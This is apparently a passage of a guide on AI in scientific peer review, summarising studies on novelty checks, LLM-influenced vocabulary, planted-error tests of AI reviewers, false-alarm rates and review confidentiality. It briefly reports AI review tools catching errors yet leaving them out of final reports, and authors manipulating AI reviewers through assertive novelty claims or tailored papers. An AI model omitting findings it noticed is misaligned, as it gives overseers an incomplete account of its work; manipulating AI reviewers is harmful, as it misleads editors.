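In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing novelty checks and one of their own, ClaimNov, which compares each claim in a proposal separately with earlier work. They reworded 95 recent machine-learning papers into 380 proposals that looked new. Some versions left the method unnamed, and the hardest started from a different theory. The researchers gave each check a proposal and a list of up to 20 papers that included the original, then repeated the test with the original removed. A good check would reject the proposal the first time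 and accept it the second. They also tested the checks on 400 AI-generated ideas that were new at the time and that researchers later at least partly carried out. The table compares ClaimNov with three of the others: a filter by Si and colleagues, the check in The AI Scientist, and one from another research agent, CoI-Agent.

| Check | Reworded papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected after the original was gone | Later-realised ideas rejected |
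|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The filter by Si and colleagues caught every copy because it rejected almost everything. CoI-Agent and ClaimNov did well at both catching copies and accepting new ideas, but the short list of papers they checked always included the original. The test therefore doesn't measure whether they could find an older idea among millions of papers, which is what a reviewer needs them to do.

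A coined term often renames just one old component of an otherwise new paper, which is harder to catch. When Liu and colleagues added one borrowed contribution to each of 100 new proposals, ClaimNov ranked the source paper first in only 25 cases. A simple keyword search ranked it first in 74, because the proposals described the borrowed idea explicitly. Keyword search would probably have done worse if the proposals had used new names for everything, which is another reason to translate a term into plain words before searching.

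### Whether AI models coin more terms

Many users complain that AI models invent labels without defining them. mcp.directory's *Stop Claude from inventing jargon* describes a Reddit post from July 2026 that drew more than 700 upvotes. One user said Claude wrote "clique" for "group" and shortened "initialVerification" to "IV" without explanation. Other commenters replied that some of the disputed words, such as "footgun", are ordinary programmers' slang.

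These are anecdotes about software plans, and people who were happy with the writing had little reason to post. Nobody seems to have compared how often AI-assisted papers and other papers coin terms. Such a study would need readers to find each new term and check whether the paper defined and measured it. Counts of individual words would miss terms that combine existing words, such as "epistemic" and "pacing".

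The same page reports that when its writers banned "blast radius", Claude wrote "impact surface" instead. It is therefore better for reviewers to ask authors to define a term or replace it with a plain description than to ask only for its removal.

### How the vocabulary of papers has changed

The evidence about existing words is much better. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022 to predict its frequency in 2024. "Delves" was 28 times as common in 2024 as predicted. Nearly all the words that surged during the pandemic were about subject matter, such as "coronavirus", while nearly all those that surged in 2024 were stylistic. Kobak and colleagues estimate that at least 13.5% of abstracts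 in 2024 were written with help from language models.

That estimate is low because it counts only the excess. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, derive a tighter limit. Let q be the share of papers that contain a marker word, p the share that would contain it if language models didn't exist, and β the share of papers written with a model's help. Even if every assisted paper contained the word, q could be no more than (1 − β)p + β. Rearranging gives:

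β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p)

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with a predicted 33%. Dividing this 17-point excess by the 67% of abstracts predicted not to contain the word implies that at least 25% had AI help. Holzwarth and colleagues use many words together to estimate that 89% of full papers had some AI help by that month. In passages of equal length, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

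The weak point is p, because nobody can observe how people would have written without language models. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) notes that this frequency "stopped being observable in November 2022", when ChatGPT came out. Holzwarth and colleagues extrapolate from the 2018–2022 trend. The estimate will be too high if authors have since picked up the words that models overuse from their reading, and too low if they avoid those words.

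Promotional words have also spread. Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (2025) reports on a study of more than 820,000 arXiv abstracts. In computer science, adjectives typical of AI-generated text, such as "seamless" and "distinctive", became about 40% more common within a few months of ChatGPT's release.

Claiming novelty may help authors if an AI model assesses their work. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined about 99,000 articles submitted to a UK research assessment. Abstracts with phrases such as "the first attempt" received ChatGPT scores about 0.1 points higher on a four-point scale. Those papers may have been more original, but Kousha and Thelwall also cite an experiment in which more assertive novelty claims generally raised AI reviewers'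 scores for the same papers.

### What polishing does to readers

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compares more than 37,000 language-technology papers from before and after ChatGPT's release. Plain words such as "use" and "good" became less common, while "utilize" and "comprehensive" became more common. To separate style from changes in topic, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 polish 3,000 passages from the earlier papers, and it made many of the same substitutions.

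Twenty experts then compared 200 of the original passages with their polished versions. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the polished version, the average was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The result for authenticity was significant (p = 0.019) and the result for trustworthiness narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), but the two are too close to treat as different findings.

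Readers benefit from the added clarity. The excitement is more of a problem for a reviewer, because rewording a passage doesn't make the research more important. The experiment was small, and current models write differently from GPT-3.5.

### When complex prose stops being a sign of quality

Reviewers once had some reason to take sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether this still holds. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three archives, dated January 2018 to June 2024, and used word patterns in the abstracts to identify those that a language model had probably helped write. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word, and quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal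 or conference by June 2024.

Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared for promotional language and in a separate set of 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, where reviewers' scores were the measure of quality. Mathijs de Vaan, who co-wrote the study, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* that reviewers now face weaker articles that "look really good on the outside".

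The study has several limits. Publication is a rough measure of quality, and a preprint from spring 2024 had little time to be published, though the result held after the researchers adjusted for the month of posting. They trained their detector on abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten, and it probably misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. The "AI-assisted" group may therefore include too many hasty authors. Reviewers may also have marked papers down because they recognised and disliked the style, in which case the scores would be a weaker measure of the science. The data end before much stronger models arrived.

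The evidence is good enough for a reviewer to stop giving credit for complex prose. But it doesn't justify assuming that an AI-assisted paper with complex prose is bad research, because the study found an average tendency across many papers, which can't be used to identify the weak ones.

### Why style is not proof

Some reviewers treat words like "crucial" as evidence that a model wrote the text. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, estimated how often this would be a mistake, using 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. They assumed that models caused all of a word's growth since 2021. Under that assumption, the share of 2025 articles containing the word that do so because of a model is the growth divided by the 2025 frequency. For "crucial", this is (60.6 − 29.8)/60.6, or 51%, so the other 49% would have contained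 the word anyway.

| Word | Articles containing it, 2021 | Articles containing it, 2025 | Would have contained it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| crucial | 29.8% | 60.6% | 49% |
| comprehensive | 21.3% | 55.9% | 38% |
| pivotal | 5.2% | 18.0% | 29% |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.1% | 22% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 10.7% | 16% |
| underscoring | 0.4% | 17.2% | 2% |

The figures in the last column are too low if some authors learned these words from other papers. The words also go out of date. "Delve" appeared in 4.9% of articles in 2024 but only 2.1% in 2025, perhaps because authors learned to delete it.

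Even the word "underscoring" doesn't show what the model did. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, caution that word counts can't distinguish text that a model generated from text that it edited, or from text by people who have copied the style. And if nearly nine in ten biomedical papers now have some AI help, a reviewer who guesses that a model was involved will usually be right without reading the paper, but the guess provides no information about the research.

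Mistakes of this kind do the most harm to people who write in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had AI help, compared with 37% from countries where most are. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that vocabulary changed most among authors whose first language differs most from English. Kobak and colleagues add that native speakers may use models just as often but be better at spotting and removing unnatural words. A reviewer who penalises those words could therefore punish a researcher in Seoul for having a paper translated and miss one in London who had a model write the whole discussion.

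A reviewer who finds a sentence vague or inflated should quote it and ask what it means. That is a fair request whoever wrote the sentence. If the journal requires disclosure of AI use, the editor should ask every author the same questions about what the model did, not only those whose English sounds suspicious.

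## Using automated review tools and knowing their error rates

An AI reviewer is a language model asked to assess a paper or an analysis. It can read a whole manuscript and write a referee report in minutes, and it will often find mistakes that a busy human referee overlooks. It will also miss some mistakes and raise wrong objections, so its users need to know how often it does each.

### How AI reviewers work

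The simplest way to automate a review is to give a chatbot the paper and ask for a referee report. Other tools split the job into steps. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool that AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, used on its 2026 submissions. The model goes through each paper five times, once each for story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can check calculations by running Python code, and it can search the web for earlier work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it.

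*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAIReview, an open-source tool that reads a paper one passage at a time. It compares each passage with its neighbours and with a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far, so it can detect when a symbol changes meaning several pages later. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) built and tested Skepthical, which relies on ordinary software where it can. It checks equations with computer algebra, recalculates numbers with code, and downloads cited papers to see whether they support the sentences that cite them.

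### Testing a tool with planted errors

Nobody has a complete list of what is wrong with an ordinary paper, so testers put errors in themselves:

1. They take papers from the relevant field, plant errors of the kinds that matter, and keep a list.
2. They run the tool on the altered copies and count how many planted errors its report correctly describes.
3. They run it on the unaltered copies and have someone judge every flag, since these papers may contain real errors too.
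4. They repeat the runs to see whether the same flags come back.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a tool can't find a newly invented error by searching the web. The tool might still find the original paper and notice what was changed, so testers should turn off web search or use unpublished papers.

The results need careful reading because most claims in most papers are sound. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are faulty. It finds 80% of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. That gives 80 correct flags and 90 false alarms, so only 47% of its flags are right. The figure depends heavily on how common faults are:

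| Faulty claims in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 300 | 240 | 70 | 77% |

If 100 of 1,000 claims are faulty, the tool leaves 830 claims unflagged, and 20 of those are faulty. A claim that passes therefore has a 2.4% chance of being faulty, down from 10% before the check.

"False-positive rate" usually means the share of sound claims that a tool flags, which is 10% in the example, but Zubeldia and colleagues use it for the share of flags that are false, which is 53%. A reviewer comparing two tools should check which of these rates each developer reports.

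### What the newest tests found

Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Some were numerical, such as swapped digits or percentages that add up to more than 100. Others were faulty equations, misrepresented citations and contradictions in the text. The table shows the share of these errors that each reviewer found, for some of the 12 reviewers tested. "Short" means a one-sentence request for a referee report, and "detailed" means long instructions on what to check.

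| Reviewer | Numerical errors, astrophysics | Numerical errors, machine learning | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short | 13.3% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5, short | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 79.5% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code, short | 42.2% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Claude Code, detailed | 91.1% | 86.7% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
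| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% | 70.6% | 76.7% |

With the same model and tools, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 scripts on the astrophysics papers when given detailed instructions and none when given the short request. A reviewer who wants a tool to recalculate the numbers should therefore ask it to do so.

For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of flags on unaltered copies were clearly false, but flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of mathematics flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Language models did most of the judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. Skepthical's mathematics module also determined which mathematics flags were false, which probably biases the results in its favor.

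A Carnegie Mellon team found much lower accuracy for some tools when it had expert scientists judge every criticism. The experts accepted 59.8% of the criticisms from Stanford's Agentic Reviewer, although fewer than 9% of that tool's flags were clearly false in the astrophysics test. The experts may have rejected criticisms that were true but not useful. They accepted 95.5% of the criticisms from the team's own tool, but it made only 4.7 per paper. OpenAIReview made 18.6 per paper, and the experts accepted 57.6% of them. That is about 11 accepted criticisms per paper from OpenAIReview and 4 or 5 from the team's tool, so a reader with time to sort through the criticisms would get more from OpenAIReview.

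Psychology papers are closer to the invented tutor manuscript. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors across ten of them, covering statistics, measurement, causal claims and generalisation. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 at about four cents per error found, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, found 57 at $8.77 each, but it found the most errors that the others missed. Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of those unrelated to planted errors were right.

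Running the same model three times found no additional errors, but combining different systems found 93 of the 100 errors. Combining tools also adds their false alarms together. Suppose two tools have the error rates in the earlier example and make their mistakes independently. Accepting every flag from either tool would find 96 of the 100 faulty claims but produce 171 false alarms, so 36% of the flags would be right. Accepting only the flags that both tools raise would find 64 faulty claims with 9 false alarms, so 88% would be right. Real tools share some mistakes, which makes both strategies less effective. A reviewer can still start with the flags that two different models both raise, then check the remaining flags that concern the main claim.

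Statistical errors are easier to catch when they are visible in a single sentence. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, changed claims in machine-learning papers to read, for example, "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)". One older open-weight model caught about 70% of such errors and another caught 17 to 28%. Across all 145 planted errors, many of which required comparing different parts of the paper, the two models together caught 12.1%. Telling them to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Newer models do far better, but the instruction is easy to add.

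A tool may also notice an error and then leave it out of the review. Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's AAAI conference. Of the errors about a paper's significance, the step devoted to significance caught 53%, but the final review included only 45%. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports the same problem with a different system. If the tool saves its working notes, it is worth searching them for anything about the main claim.

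Planted errors have limits as a test. A language model usually writes them, so they may be errors that language models notice easily. When Nguyen and colleagues checked 40 of theirs by hand, 33 were clearly errors, 2 were not errors and 5 were ambiguous. None of these tests gave the altered papers to human referees, so we can't tell from a 71% detection rate whether GPT-5.5 is better or worse than a person.

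### Comparisons with human reviews

Other studies compare the quality of AI and human reviews, usually by having someone rate both kinds of review for the same papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with unusually strong human reviews. They used 124 papers and 134 reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

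Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, once with the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a tailored prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews and favoured the AI reviews on every criterion. The AI reviews' rate of incorrect claims was about a third of the human rate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 favoured Claude in 132 decided comparisons. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), three former journal editors who didn't know which review was which also chose Claude's in 26 of 30 pairs.

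A language model may prefer text by other language models, so King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style. The editors' choices also make it unlikely that such a preference explains the whole result. A larger gap is that nobody knew which errors the 124 papers contained, so the study shows that the AI reviews were more useful to read and contained fewer mistakes, but not what share of the papers' faults they caught. The human reviewers' job was also to help authors revise. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) accepts that AI can do this job but argues that decisions about what to publish still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers.

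King and Worthington also cite a comparison of reviews of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. This may be partly because articles usually have several human reviewers, who notice different things.

In *AI as a peer reviewer*, Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared the quality of AI and human reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal. They rewrote 41 AI reviews and 77 human ones in a common format, and two editors scored them without knowing which were which. The article reports that AI did significantly better on five of seven criteria, but its table also marks a sixth, understanding of the manuscript, as significant (p = 0.031). With a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, at most four of these differences would remain significant.

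The AI reviews agreed with the journal's decision on 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority of human reviewers. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI is "non-inferior", or not meaningfully worse. But they didn't specify in advance how much worse would matter, and the sample is so small that the AI's agreement rate could be anywhere from roughly 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the editors presumably read their reports before deciding.

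### Liking a review and catching errors

The AAAI trial measured both, with separate methods. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones, for less than $1 each. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest gap for identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). They rated the AI reviews worse for dwelling on minor issues, making technical errors of their own and giving unhelpful suggestions. Among the conference's reviewers and committee members, 49% agreed that the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

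These are opinions, and the AI reviews may have been easier to like because they contained no score or recommendation. The evidence on accuracy comes from the planted errors, of which the AAAI tool found 64%, compared with 43% for the same model with a single prompt. So the respondents had some reason to praise its technical checks, even though it missed more than a third of the errors.

A tool that can usually tell a weaker paper from a stronger one may still miss most errors. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Reviewer3 pairs of stronger and weaker papers, it made more comments on the weaker one about 80% of the time, but in the same study it found only 26.5% of the planted errors. User votes are also an imperfect guide to whether a comment is correct. Of 283 comments that OpenAIReview's users disliked, 39% were false alarms, but 22% were correct points that the author had dismissed.

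### Whether the score stays the same

Some tools also score each paper. Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had several models review 200 conference papers ten times each under identical conditions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. Two other models did so for only about a third.

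Voss treats this as a basic failure, but requiring ten identical scores is a strict standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would repeat it in all ten runs for about 57% of papers (0.945^10). Depending on the model, scores for 91.5 to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all the runs. Human review is not much more consistent. *APRES* (2026) cites experiments at a large machine-learning conference which suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review. It also found AI review committees more consistent than human ones.

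An AI reviewer's ratings depend far more on which model is used than on which run. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Three rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku did so for 7%. Two reviews by the same model differed by less than a point on average. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, human reviewers recommended rejecting 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. Scores also change between versions of the same model, so *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) argues against treating them as stable measurements of quality.

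A consistent tool can also make the same mistake every time. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Keane, 2026) describes six independent runs in which Claude planned and ran an analysis of eye-clinic records. All six wrongly left out the same 184 cases because of one boundary error in the code. Repeating a run reveals random errors but not systematic ones like this. A reviewer should therefore read the tool's specific objections and ignore its score.

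### Why the final report can't reveal selection

A paper whose p = 0.041 came from one planned test can read exactly like one whose author picked that result from 24 analyses. A tool that reads only the paper is equally likely to flag either, so its flag doesn't help tell them apart (the Bayes factor is 1). A better model would have the same problem, because the information isn't in the text.

Real papers sometimes contain clues that a result was selected, such as an odd exclusion rule or a p-value just under 0.05, and a tool can point these out. Nguyen and colleagues included p-hacking among the errors they planted, and OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in the category that contained it. But they planted the p-hacking by editing the paper's text, so the text contained evidence of it, which may not be true when a real author selects a result.

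In a case closer to what a reviewer faces, Litvak deleted from one paper the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. No system flagged either omission. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions of this kind. Human referees have similar trouble when they see only the chosen analysis, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, where most of the opposing analyses passed review.

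Workflow records make verdicts much more accurate, as in the audit by Luo and colleagues. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites newer figures from the audit's 2026 version, in which 53.7% of verdicts were right with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the records. Records also expose coding errors. In one of Keane's runs, faulty code raised a measure of how well the model ranked patients from 0.749 to 0.867, and nobody could have detected this from the output alone.

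### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using tools for checks that have a definite answer and having people confirm what the tools flag and judge the paper as a whole. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the comments on 70 papers and found that human reviewers had written 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about novelty and other questions about the whole paper.

| Task | What to automate | What a person must do |
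|---|---|---|
| P-values, means and t-statistics | Recalculate them with fixed code, such as statcheck | Look for rounding or a correction that explains a mismatch |
| Numbers in the abstract, text and tables | Have an AI reviewer compare them and quote both passages | Read both passages |
| Equations | Check them with computer algebra | Rework every flagged step |
| Citations | Retrieve the cited papers and compare them with the claims | Read the cited passage |
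| Missing information | Put a fixed list of questions to the tool | Ask the authors for what is missing |
| Selection | Search the session log for analyses of the main claim | Count them and judge why the authors chose one |
| Novelty, importance and publication | Search for related work | Decide |

The list of questions helps the tools catch omissions they would otherwise miss. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that models do well on targeted questions with verifiable answers. For the invented manuscript, the reviewer could ask whether it states how many students the researchers excluded, lists every outcome they measured, and gives the date of an analysis plan. The answer to each question is no, so the reviewer would ask the authors for the missing information.

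A person should confirm every flag before it goes into a referee report, because a false alarm can make authors lose days of work or an acceptance. Checking is much quicker if the tool is required to quote the passage behind each flag. Flags about mathematics and accusations of misconduct need the most care. Unflagged papers need some care too, because authors can mislead AI reviewers by tailoring papers to them, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

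### What confidentiality rules allow

Journals normally share manuscripts with referees in confidence, so a referee who uploads one to an outside service may break the rules. The rules vary by venue. Voss reports that the ICLR conference required anyone who used a language model in a 2026 review to disclose it. The ICML conference assigned each 2026 reviewer one of two policies on AI use, according to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026). The AAAI conference ran the tool itself, so referees did not have to decide whether to upload papers.

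A referee should read the policy first and ask the editor if it's unclear. Recalculating a p-value in a spreadsheet reveals nothing about the paper to others. An open-weight model on the referee's own computer keeps the text private, but the journal may still forbid its use or require the referee to disclose it. If the paper is already public and the policy allows AI help, the referee can run a tool on the public version. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* took this approach and sent no unpublished review material to any model.

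Data and session logs need stricter handling than the manuscript because they may contain personal information. The invented trial's log, for example, could include 80 students' grades and their conversations with the tutor. The authors should remove names and other identifying details before sharing the log, and the referee should get the editor's permission before entering any of it into an outside tool.
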